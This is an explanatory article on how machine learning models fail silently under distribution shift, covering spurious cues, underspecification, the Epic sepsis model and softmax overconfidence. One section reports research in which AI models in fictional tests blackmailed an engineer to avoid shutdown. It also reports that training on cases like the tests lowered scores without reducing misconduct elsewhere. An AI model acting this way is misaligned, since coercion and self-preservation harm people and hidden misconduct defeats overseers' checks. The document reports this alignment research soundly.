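# How machine learning systems fail silently under stress and distribution shift, and how to evaluate them

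## How a learned model's failures differ from software faults

Machine learning makes computer programs from examples instead of hand-written rules. To build a program that detects lung disease, a developer collects thousands of chest X-rays, each labeled healthy or diseased, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers in a general-purpose formula until its outputs match most of the labels. The finished formula is the model. It returns an answer for any X-ray of the right size, even one unlike anything in the collection, and that answer may be wrong. A silent failure is a wrong or degraded output that looks normal and triggers no error, alarm or drop in reported confidence.

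Silent failures are a particular worry under distribution shift, which is any difference between the data a model meets and the data its developers trained and tested it on. They are also a worry under stress, meaning conditions harsher than those of the ordinary test, such as noise, rare events or faulty tools. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) remark in *Failing Loudly* that machine learning systems "tend to fail silently" when something unexpected arrives, whereas one might hope that well-designed software would give a warning. Machine learning systems fail this way partly because of how developers build and test them.

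### Training, testing and the average

During training, the algorithm adjusts the model's numbers. A model can score well on its training examples by memorizing them, so before training starts, developers set aside some of the data as a held-out test set. After training, they run the model on this set and count the correct answers. If 9,700 of 10,000 are correct, they report an accuracy of 97%.

That percentage is an estimate of something, and it helps to write down what. Let x stand for an input, y for the right answer and f(x) for the model's output. The data distribution P(x,y) gives how often each pairing of input and right answer occurs. Score each case 0 if the model is right and 1 if it is wrong, and call that score L. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, write the probability of a wrong answer as

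R = ∫ L(y, f(x)) P(x,y) dx dy,

which is the average score over all cases, each weighted by how often it turns up. Accuracy is 1 − R. Since P(x,y) sits inside the integral, accuracy is a property of a model and a stream of cases together, and the same model has a different accuracy on a different stream.

Developers who carry a test result over to real use therefore assume that cases are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). "Independent" means that one case has no bearing on which case comes next. "Identically distributed" means that training, test and future cases all come from the same source. If the assumption holds, 97% accuracy on 10,000 test cases puts the true accuracy within about a third of a percentage point of that figure, at the 95% confidence level. This margin covers only random variation in sampling from that source. A hospital with older patients and a different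 scanner has a different P(x,y), and doubling the original test set would not reduce that difference.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

The distribution splits into two factors:

P(x,y) = P(x) P(y|x).

Here P(x) is the mix of inputs, and P(y|x) is the relation between an input and its right answer.

In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x) does not. For example, a program that sorts family photographs might be trained mostly on pictures from summer holidays, then receive dim indoor shots from its users in December. The right answer for any given picture is the same as before, but the program now gets many more pictures of a kind that was scarce in training.

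In concept shift, P(y|x) changes. If a model that estimates rents from floor area and district is given the same flats five years later, it may be wrong about nearly all of them because rents have gone up.

Label shift is easier to describe if we split the distribution the other way, as P(x,y) = P(y) P(x|y). The share of each answer, P(y), changes, while the cases that belong to each answer look the same as before. For example, a clinic sees far more influenza in January than in July, and this can hurt a model even though the symptoms are the same. Moreno-Torres and colleagues, who call label shift "prior probability shift", give an example with two classes whose measurements form bell curves around −1.5 and 1.5. With equal numbers in each class, the best dividing line is at 0. When the class on the right grows to 80% of cases, the best line moves to the left of 0, but the trained classifier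 still divides at 0.

Researchers have used these names inconsistently. Moreno-Torres and colleagues collected contradictory definitions of covariate shift, including two in the same paper that were not equivalent. Their own definitions depend on the direction of causation. They reserve covariate shift for problems where the input determines the answer (a cardholder's behaviour determines whether there is fraud) and label shift for problems where the answer produces the input (a disease produces symptoms). Most later authors are less strict. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) defines all three shifts by which factor changes, and adds a "contextual" shift, as when a self-driving car takes a tunnel under a river because its planned bridge is closed. Both factors can also change at once. In 2012, Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought this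 was rarer than the other shifts and impossible to solve.

Rabanser and colleagues point out that real data shift constantly, often with negligible effect on accuracy, although in theory, without further assumptions, the damage has no upper limit. How much a shift hurts depends on whether it moves cases toward inputs the model handles poorly.

Suppose a model reads road signs from a car's camera. On clear days it is right 99% of the time, and in fog 60% of the time. Clear days make up 95% of the test set and fog 5%. The average accuracy is

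0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.9705, or about 97%.

Now the manufacturer starts selling the car in a region where fog accounts for 40% of driving:

0.60 × 0.99 + 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.834, or about 83%.

The error rate has risen from about 3% to about 17%, although the camera, the code and the numbers inside the model have not changed since the test. Accuracy in each kind of weather is also the same. Only the mix of weather has changed, which makes this a covariate shift. The original test data already showed the weakness, since two thirds of all the errors came from the foggy 5%, but a single average hid it. If r is the share of fog, average accuracy is 0.99 − 0.39r, so a move to a sunnier region would also have been a shift, but it would have raised the score.

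### Fault, error and failure

When a product goes from 3 mistakes in 100 to 17, an engineer would normally look for the part that broke. Dependability engineering, the study of when people are justified in relying on a system, has a standard vocabulary for that search. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a *fault* as the cause of an error, for instance a plus sign in the code where there should be a minus. A fault may lie dormant for years. When some input activates it, it produces an *error*, a part of the system's internal state that is wrong, such as a negative account balance in memory. Many errors have no further effect, because the program overwrites the bad value or never uses it. If an error causes the service people receive to deviate from correct service, that event is a *failure*. One component's failure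 can then act as a fault in another component.

Other engineers use the same words differently. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows an international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, in which an error can be a human action and a fault is the manifestation of that error in the software, so the error comes before the fault. This section uses the 2004 order.

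A misread road sign is a failure in this sense, but the fault behind it is much harder to identify. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024) counts semantically wrong text from an AI service as a failure, and accepts flawed algorithms, model design or poor data as the fault that caused it. By that account, the fault in the case of the car in fog could be a training set with too little fog, although the same training set gave a product that worked acceptably in the first region. Some specialists doubt that "defect" is the right word at all. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) notes that many experts would as readily call misclassification a feature of machine learning as a bug.

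The 2004 taxonomy covers such cases. Avižienis and colleagues judge failure against what the system is for, which the written specification only describes. A system can comply with its specification and still fail its users. The fault then lies in the specification, and people may recognise it only after the harm is done. Automotive safety standards draw a similar distinction. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), ISO 26262 deals with failures caused by faults, while ISO 21448 deals with hazards caused by foreseeable misuse or by functions that are insufficient for the situation, which can arise even when all the electronics are working properly. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) describes one such hazard, in which an automated car passes a row of parked vehicles and cannot predict the movements of a pedestrian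 hidden behind them. Nothing in the car is defective, but its specification left out occluded areas where a person might be standing.

The 2004 paper also distinguishes a service failure, which is a single deviation from correct service, from a dependability failure, which occurs when service failures become more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. This distinction fits learned models rather well. The road-sign model went on sale with a known error rate of about 3 in 100, so one misread sign is not evidence of a problem. The rise from 3 to 17 in 100 is evidence of one, but to measure it, someone has to know the right answer for many cases.

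### Why a crash is easier to notice

A mistake in conventional software can be caught at several points. Rabanser and colleagues describe the usual sequence, in which the compiler, which translates source code into a runnable program, can reject a function that receives the wrong type of input, and other problems trigger warnings or exceptions while the program runs. The software misbehaves unnoticed only if all of these checks miss the mistake.

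A crash can do great damage and still be easy to find. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a flawed configuration file that brought down 8.5 million Windows machines, including some at airlines, banks and hospitals. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026) recounts that engineers identified the flaw within hours and sent out a repair, but the disruption lasted for days because many machines had to be restarted by hand. The company had validated its code months earlier and released "only" data that night. Shaw takes this as a sign that developers check data less often than code, and data largely determine how a learned model behaves.

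When the road-sign model reads a 30 as an 80, by contrast, no exception occurs. The input is an image of the right size, the multiplications and additions run exactly as written, and the output passes a type check because it is a valid speed limit with a valid confidence score. Avižienis and colleagues would class this as a *content failure* (the information delivered is wrong) that is also *unsignaled* (no warning goes with it). In their account, signals come from mechanisms that check whether the delivered service is correct, and a mechanism could check this output only if it already had the right answer.

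Dependability engineers use the word "silent" to mean nearly the opposite of what it means here. In the 2004 taxonomy, a silent failure is one in which the system delivers no service at all, as when a networked computer stops sending messages. Engineers often want this behaviour. As IEEE's *Failure state* explains, a fail-silent design stops producing output rather than producing wrong output, which makes detection simpler for downstream components. A misread road sign is the kind of wrong output such a design is meant to prevent.

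### Quiet failures in ordinary software

Conventional programs can fail silently too. Lou, Jing and Huang (2022), in *Demystifying and Checking Silent Semantic Violations in Large Distributed Systems*, sampled failure reports from nine widely used systems that run across many machines, including databases and file stores. On average, 39% of the failures were silent, meaning the system broke one of its guarantees and kept running with no crash, timeout or error code. Some of these silent failures destroyed data. The share ranged from 20% to 57% across the systems, and it covers only failures that somebody noticed and reported.

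Ordinary programs can also get worse with age. Avižienis and colleagues describe "software aging", in which a running program gradually uses up memory or accumulates rounding errors until it slows down or stops. A learned model can get worse over time too, though the cause may be a change in the world around it. Conventional code can also do exactly what its programmers wrote and still cause an accident. Shaw retells the case of a chemical reactor whose control program was written to leave all "controlled variables" as they were if a fault occurred. The process engineers meant temperature and pressure, but the programmers thought they meant the valve settings. When a fault occurred just after the computer had opened the catalyst valve, the program left the valve open and the reactor overheated.

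Learned systems also break in the same ways as ordinary software. Papasian and Underwood (2020), in *How ML Breaks*, reviewed outages of one of Google's largest and oldest machine learning pipelines and found that most had little to do with machine learning and more to do with running the pipeline on many machines at once. The study covers only one pipeline, and outage records may well favour failures that people could see. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) assembled 13,602 documented faults from 40 agentic systems, programs in which an AI model carries out tasks using software tools. Many were simple implementation mistakes that became hard to diagnose because weak error handling and sparse logs hid the cause. An AI product can therefore fail silently for reasons unrelated to its model.

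So the difference is one of degree, and it depends mostly on how much of the correct behaviour someone can write down. Of the 109 silent failures that Lou and colleagues studied closely, 87% broke a rule stated in the documentation or the settings. One involved ZooKeeper, a service that other programs use to keep track of one another. ZooKeeper is supposed to delete certain records when the program that created them disconnects. A program crashed, its record stayed, and other programs kept trying to contact something that was no longer there. The rule that was broken fits in a sentence, and a computer can test it. Engineers can also make such failures visible. The database MongoDB, which had the lowest share of silent failures, ships with its internal checks switched on, so a broken rule stops the program. In *Deriving Semantic Checkers from Tests to Detect Silent Failures*, Lou, Parikesit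 and colleagues (2025) generated such checks automatically from existing test code and caught 15 of the 20 real silent failures they reproduced.

Shaw describes specifications of real software as partial and always changing, and argues that engineers should ask how much confidence each important property of a system needs instead of hoping for full proof. Even so, a database has thousands of rules that a program can check. The central requirement on the road-sign model is that it should output 30 when the sign reads 30. That requirement is clear, but a program that could check it on every image would have to read the signs correctly itself. Developers use machine learning for tasks where nobody can write such a program, which also makes the resulting models hard to test.

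## Why test accuracy does not carry over to new places

The road-sign model lost accuracy in its new region because fog, which it had always handled badly, was more common there. A model can also lose accuracy on cases it seemed to handle well in testing, if it relied on a cue that predicts the right answer only where the data was collected.

### Cues that work in one place

Suppose a farm's cameras photograph equal numbers of cows and horses, and a model has to tell them apart. The farm keeps most of its cows on grass and most of its horses in a sandy paddock, so the background indicates the right animal in 95% of the photographs. The developers want the model to use the animal's outline, but many photographs are dark or blurred, and the outline indicates the right animal in only 85% of them. On held-out photographs from the same farm, a model that uses the background scores 95% and a model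 that uses the outline scores 85%, so a developer who compares the two scores will pick the model that uses the background.

At a second farm, cows and horses share one grassy field. The background model labels almost every animal a cow and is right 50% of the time, no better than chance. The outline model still scores 85%. At a third farm, where the horses are on grass and the cows are on sand, the background model would do much worse than chance.

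Suppose the background and the outline go wrong independently of each other. The background is right and the outline wrong in 0.95 × 0.15 = 14.25% of photographs, and the reverse happens in 0.05 × 0.85 = 4.25%. When the two cues conflict, the background is therefore right about 77% of the time, so always following it gives the fewest mistakes on the first farm. More photographs from that farm would not change this. *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (2022) proves more generally that there are problems where the model with the lowest possible error on the training distribution is nearly perfect there but fails on another distribution.

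A cue like the background has a spurious correlation with the answer, which means it predicts the answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. The change between farms is a covariate shift because a person who saw the whole photograph would label it the same way on every farm, even though the relation between the background alone and the answer has changed.

Researchers study the effect with ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits coloured so that colour correlates with the label. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) describes a version with three groups of images. The correlation runs in the usual direction in two groups, with strengths of 90% and 80%, and in the opposite direction in the third. Standard training methods kept high accuracy on the first two groups but did poorly on the third. Adding a group with a 70% correlation in the usual direction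 left a wide gap between the worst group and the typical one, while adding a group with the correlation reversed narrowed the gap a great deal. Extra data seem to help mainly when they include cases that contradict the colour cue.

Medical data contain such cues too. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a case reported by Winkler and colleagues in 2019. A model for diagnosing skin lesions relied strongly on the ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they thought cancerous. The doctors may have known things the photograph did not show, so the most accurate model on those data had to use the ink. In a clinic, however, the model is supposed to help with the diagnosis before anyone has marked the lesion.

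In 2020 Geirhos and colleagues called such failures "shortcut learning". As D'Amour and colleagues summarise the argument, many rules can score well on held-out data, but only some match the solution the developers intended. Seemingly arbitrary details, such as the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters, can make one rule easier to learn than another.

### Equal scores, different models

On the first farm the data favour the wrong cue, so every model trained on them will have the same defect. D'Amour and colleagues described a different problem, which arises when the data favour neither cue. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. Which of these models results then depends on arbitrary details of training.

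Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model of infectious disease, β is the rate at which infected people pass the disease on, and D is the number of days for which they stay infectious on average. Early in an outbreak, when almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people I grows as

dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) I,

so early case counts reveal the difference β − 1/D and nothing else. Take β = 0.3 with D = 10, and β = 1.2 with D = 1. Both pairs give growth of 0.2 per day and fit the early counts equally well. The share of the population infected at the peak is 1 − (1 + ln βD)/βD, which comes to 30% for the first pair and 1.5% for the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model by computer, the forecast depended on the value of D from which the program happened to start.

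In their main experiments, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number from which the training program generates its random choices. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary test barely predicted its score on the pixelated photographs. The copies also disagreed more on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs that show objects in unusual settings and positions. For the kinds of object that appear in both collections, two copies gave different answers on 51% of the ObjectNet photographs, compared with about 25% of the ordinary test photographs.

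A larger network, first trained on about 300 million other images, did much better on average, scoring 86.2% on the ordinary test and 55.5% on the pixelated one. But it was still underspecified, because the scores of 30 copies had a standard deviation of 1.9 points when D'Amour and colleagues reduced the contrast of the images, compared with 0.1 on the ordinary test.

The same thing happened with medical images and with text. Ten copies of a model for detecting diabetic eye disease varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two of the copies gave risk estimates that matched actual outcomes about equally well for the four familiar cameras, but they differed clearly for the fifth. In the text example, 100 versions of BERT that differed only in their random seeds rated how similar two sentences were, and their ratings had a correlation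 of between 0.87 and 0.90 with people's. The correlation between how strongly each version associated professions with men or women and actual employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

A developer who retrains a product on the same data could change how it behaves in the field without changing its test score. In the farm example, switching to the outline lowers test accuracy by ten points. But when a procedure is underspecified, some of the models with tied test scores may already use the right features, and choosing one of those need not lower accuracy, though the developer needs some other test to find it.

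### Accuracy on the line

A large set of measurements suggests that a held-out score can still be informative about accuracy in new places. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy in-distribution (on data from the same source as its training data) against its accuracy out-of-distribution (on data from a different source). For several pairs of image collections, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line, which accounted for over 99% of the variation between models. For satellite images from later years, the line accounted for 98%. Changing the size of the training set or the length of training moved a model along the line but not off it.

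The models lost accuracy on the new data, but the ones that were more accurate in-distribution were usually more accurate out-of-distribution too. Researchers call this pattern *accuracy on the line*.

Miller and colleagues offered a simple theory of how it can come about. Imagine two classes whose measurements form bell-shaped clouds in a space with very many dimensions. A shift shrinks the distance between the clouds by a factor α, widens them by a factor γ and pushes them some way in a random direction. Then, for models that draw a straight boundary between the clouds,

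Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(old accuracy),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. If α/γ is 0.7, a model with 95% accuracy falls to about 88%, and a model with 85% falls to about 77%. The better model stays ahead.

The farm example gives the opposite result because it breaks one of the theory's conditions. The shift has to be random with respect to what the models have learned, but the move to the second farm disables the cue that one of the models uses. Miller and colleagues note that the straight line can disappear if an adversary who knows the models chooses the shift.

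"Accuracy on the Line" also reports exceptions to the linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. In Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images used to train models to detect breast cancer, the test images come from a hospital that is not in the training data and stains and scans its slides differently. Models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored between about 50%, which is chance, and 95% at the new hospital. Adding a simple kind of random noise to photographs also disrupted the linear relationship.

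I think the two sets of results are easier to reconcile than they look.

Miller and colleagues compared models that differed widely in accuracy, while D'Amour and colleagues compared copies that differed by less than a point. A model that scores ten points higher on the ordinary test will usually score higher elsewhere too, but when two models nearly tie, the test gives a developer very little evidence about which will do better elsewhere.

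### Subsets where the order reverses

Many researchers read accuracy on the line as evidence that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the pattern can result from averaging over different kinds of cases. Suppose model A is right on 95% of 700 ordinary images and 50% of 300 unusual ones, while model B is right on 85% and 70%. Overall, A scores 81.5% and B scores 80.5%, so A looks slightly better even though it is far worse on the unusual images.

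Their method for finding such subsets, OODSelect, starts with hundreds or thousands of models of varied design, all trained on the same data. The researchers record each model's in-distribution accuracy and which out-of-distribution cases it gets right. They then fix a subset size S and search for the S cases where accuracy correlates most negatively with in-distribution accuracy. Correlation ranges from +1, when the two accuracies rise together in a straight line, to −1, when one falls in a straight line as the other rises. There are too many subsets to try them all, so the program gives each case a weight between 0 and 1 and gradually adjusts the weights to lower the correlation, with a penalty if the weights do not add up to S.

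The chest X-ray models were trained on four collections and tested on a fifth. Over all 71,433 test images, the correlation was 0.85. OODSelect found a subset of 30,000 images where it was −0.99 and one of 55,000 where it was −0.46. At 60,000 images, the correlation was no longer negative. The table gives the largest subset in each dataset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

| Test data | Cases | Largest reversed subset | Share |
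|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Everyday objects (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wildlife cameras | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Sketches of objects (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

Picking cases after seeing the results can produce odd patterns by luck, so the reversal needs to be tested on models that were not used to pick the subsets. Salaudeen and colleagues chose each subset using 60% of the models, tuned the search on another 20%, and measured the correlation on the remaining 20%. The reversal persisted, though it was weaker when the final models came from entirely different families of network. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. The reversal is therefore unlikely to be an accident of particular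 models.

The sizes in the table may be well above the share of cases on which better models do worse. Once the program has collected those cases, it can add many ordinary ones before the overall correlation rises above −0.3, so a set containing 77% of the X-rays may include many on which better models do not do worse. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026) that the model with the best average may be the worst one on anything from 6% to 75% of the cases in a new setting. A correlation of −0.3 can't support that claim, because it describes a tendency across many models and doesn't establish which one is worst.

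Wrong labels could also produce a reversal, because a better model is more likely to disagree with a wrong label. Salaudeen and colleagues tried to rule out general difficulty, including label noise, by looking at the cases that models most often got wrong. The correlation on those cases was usually near zero. But when nearly every model fails on a case, the results vary too little between models to show much correlation, so this check does not rule out mislabeled cases on which models differ.

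It is also hard to say what the selected cases have in common. In the chest X-rays, a group of disorders of the lung lining appeared in 68% of the subset, compared with 61% of the full set. Models that were better overall did worse on patients with these disorders, an enlarged heart or an enlarged central chest area. Most of the other datasets have no such records to compare. This limits what a hospital can do with the result, because worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where a model does worst, is useful only if someone can define that group.

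General-purpose models trained on both images and text, which the researchers had not trained on these datasets, did not show the reversal. Their correlations on the selected subsets ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues caution against reading this as robustness, since both halves of each dataset may have been equally new to these models, or equally familiar. In the conference abstract, they also write that the positive correlation "can be" an artifact of aggregation, which is milder than the preprint abstract's "is often".

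### One sepsis model, many hospitals

Hospitals' use of the Epic Sepsis Model has been a practical test of whether accuracy carries over to new places. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, whose software holds patient records for a large share of US hospitals, released the model in 2018. It gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100, updates the score every 15 minutes, and alerts staff if it passes a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

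The usual measure for such a model is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and random scores give 0.5. The AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients, so changing the threshold does not affect it.

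Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for version 1 of its sepsis model, based on three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) collected the independent evaluations. Across 11 sets of results, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, all below Epic's range, with a pooled value of 0.65. In an evaluation at the University of Michigan, the model caught 33% of the patients with sepsis at a threshold of 6, and 12% of its alerts were correct. A patient the model misses has a low score, as a healthy patient does, so nothing on the screen reveals the mistake.

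*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists possible reasons for the gap. One is that version 1 used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so this input is rather like the ink around the skin lesions.

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It uses a different type of model, and hospitals can tune it on data from their own past patients before they use it. Wong and colleagues evaluated it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it. In the table, sensitivity is the share of sepsis cases the model catches, and positive predictive value is the share of flagged encounters that involve sepsis.

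| Health system | AUROC | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | Encounters with sepsis | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 4.1% | 0.13 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 6.4% | 0.26 |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 3.5% | 0.25 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 1.8% | 0.20 |

Version 2 beat version 1 at every site, where version 1 reached an AUROC of only 0.65 to 0.84. Both versions scored the same patients, so the comparison is fair. However, the study cannot separate the effect of the new design from the effect of local tuning. It also excluded 10% to 30% of the sepsis cases at each site, because those patients met the criteria within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet.

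Even with these better rankings, the threshold does not carry over. A hospital in Michigan needs a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its sepsis cases, so it would catch fewer if it copied MetroHealth's threshold of 35. The software would run normally and send fewer alerts, which staff might well welcome.

Positive predictive value changes with the share of patients who have sepsis, p:

PPV = 0.60p / [0.60p + (1 − specificity)(1 − p)].

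Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis whom the model leaves unflagged. MetroHealth had the best specificity, 96%, but only 20% of its flagged encounters involved sepsis, because sepsis was so rare there. If sepsis had been as common there as in Oregon, that share would have been about 50% according to the formula, and the difference is due to label shift.

The AUROC also depends on who the patients are. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested a locally trained version 2 on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the Boston area. The AUROC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. About two thirds of all encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and most of those patients are easy to rank below someone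 with sepsis. Differences in the share of such patients may also explain part of the variation between the four health systems, since the two with the highest AUROC had the shortest typical visits. The AUROC also changed with the definition of sepsis. The same scores gave 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94 under three official definitions.

As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 and more than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

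### Training a language model to behave well

Developers of language models face the same difficulty when they train for good conduct. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes such a case at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Earlier tests had placed AI models in fictional dilemmas where they could reach a goal, or avoid being shut down, by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer. Models from several companies, including Claude, sometimes did so.

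Kutasov and colleagues generated about 10,000 examples in which an AI faces a dilemma similar to those in the tests and refuses the unethical option. After Claude Sonnet 4 was trained on them, its rate of misconduct, averaged over three tests, fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

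Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but did not reduce misconduct on separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included such cases, had a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues point out that this kind of training is risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without reducing it much.

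Training carried over better when the examples showed a user facing the ethical dilemma and the AI giving careful advice. With only 3 million tokens (word fragments) of these examples, Claude did as well on the original tests as it had with about 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, and it had the best overall result on the audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit Anthropic's written principles, the misconduct rate was 19%. Training on documents about those principles, together with stories about AIs that behave well, also helped, and in one experiment cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

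Kutasov and colleagues attribute the original failures to a gap in the training data. Most of Claude's earlier safety training consisted of ordinary conversations, but in the dilemmas the model acted on its own with software tools. They suggest that in this unfamiliar setting, the model reverted to patterns from its initial training on text, which includes many stories about dangerous AIs. Consistent with this, misconduct was more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

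A result in *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) parallels underspecification. Two models first read different documents about the principles they were meant to follow, then received identical training in good behaviour. They ended up with different values, so the shared examples did not determine which principles a model would learn from them.

The evidence for broader training comes from one company's models, mostly its small and mid-sized ones. Kutasov and colleagues do not fully understand why some of their methods work. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the blackmail and sabotage tests, but the researchers say they cannot rule out harmful actions in situations their tests do not cover.

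## Why a model can be confident where it is wrong

Most classifiers report a confidence with each answer. Grass meant a cow in 95% of the photographs used to train the background model, so it reports about 95% confidence for a cow on grass wherever the photograph comes from. On the second farm the model does no better than chance, but its confidence doesn't fall to 50%, which would have let the farmer see that something was wrong. The confidence depends on the same cue as the answer, so it can stay high when the cue is no longer reliable.

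### How scores become percentages

A neural network that sorts inputs into K classes first computes a score for each class, which can be any positive or negative number. A function called softmax then turns the scores into percentages. If f₁, …, f_K are the scores, the confidence in class k is

p_k = exp(f_k) / [exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K)].

The results are all positive and add up to 1. With two classes, the formula simplifies to p₁ = 1/(1 + exp(−g)), where g = f₁ − f₂ is the gap between the scores. A gap of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73%, 5 gives 99.3% and 10 gives 99.995%.

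Softmax percentages depend only on the gaps between a model's scores. Suppose the farm model gives a clear photograph of a cow scores of 12 for "cow" and 7 for "horse", and gives a photograph of a tractor −3 and −8. Softmax returns 99.3% cow for both. The tractor scored low on both classes, but softmax loses that information when it divides by the total. The percentages have to add up to 100 and the model has no class for anything else, so 99.3% means only that "cow" scored much higher than "horse", and doesn't measure how much the photograph resembles anything in the training data.

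Training also widens the gaps between class scores. The usual procedure penalises the model by −log p, where p is its confidence in the right class. For two classes, the penalty is 0.31 at a gap of 1 and 0.007 at a gap of 5. It never reaches zero, so making a correct answer more confident always reduces it a little further. The penalty is well justified because it makes the percentages estimates of how probable each class is given the input, but those estimates are backed by data only where there were training examples.

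### Far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for a large family of networks the problem gets worse with distance. These networks use an operation called ReLU, which passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For any given input, then, each unit in the network is either on or off. As long as the pattern of on and off units stays the same, the network only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds, so each class score is a linear function of the input:

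f_k(x) = v_k·x + a_k.

A network has finitely many units and so finitely many patterns. These patterns divide the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, each with its own values of v_k and a_k. Each region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it.

Now take almost any input x and multiply it by a growing number α. The point αx moves away from the origin in a straight line. It cannot leave a region and come back, because the region is convex, and it will eventually run out of new regions to enter. Beyond some distance it therefore stays in one region for good. With two classes, the gap between the scores there is

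g(α) = α(v₁ − v₂)·x + (a₁ − a₂).

The first term grows in proportion to α, and the second is constant. For example, if the gap is 0.5α − 2, then α values of 6, 14 and 24 give gaps of 1, 5 and 10, and confidences of 73%, 99.3% and 99.995%. With more classes, the same argument applies to the gap between the leading class and each of the others. Confidence approaches 100% even though there may be no training example nearby.

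"Almost any" excludes directions in which two classes tie exactly. The theorem also requires that no two classes have the same v in the final region. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that violates this condition.

Temperature scaling, a common fix for overconfidence, divides all the scores by a constant T before the softmax. With T = 2.5, a gap of 5 shrinks to 2 and the confidence drops from 99.3% to 88%. The theorem still applies, because a gap that grows without limit still does so when divided by 2.5. Rejecting answers below a confidence threshold doesn't help either, because the confident wrong answers are above it.

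The theorem concerns inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not directly cover images, whose pixels have a maximum brightness, or language models, whose inputs are word fragments from a fixed list. Hein and colleagues therefore tested image networks by multiplying random noise until each network was 99.9% confident. The typical factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 28.1 for one trained on photographs of house numbers. When they then forced the pixels back into the permitted range, the networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the noise images. Plain noise gave a lower average confidence of between 46% and 83%, depending on the network.

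Not every learned classifier behaves like this. In a radial basis function (RBF) network, each score is a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training examples x_l:

f_k(x) = Σ_l w_kl exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²).

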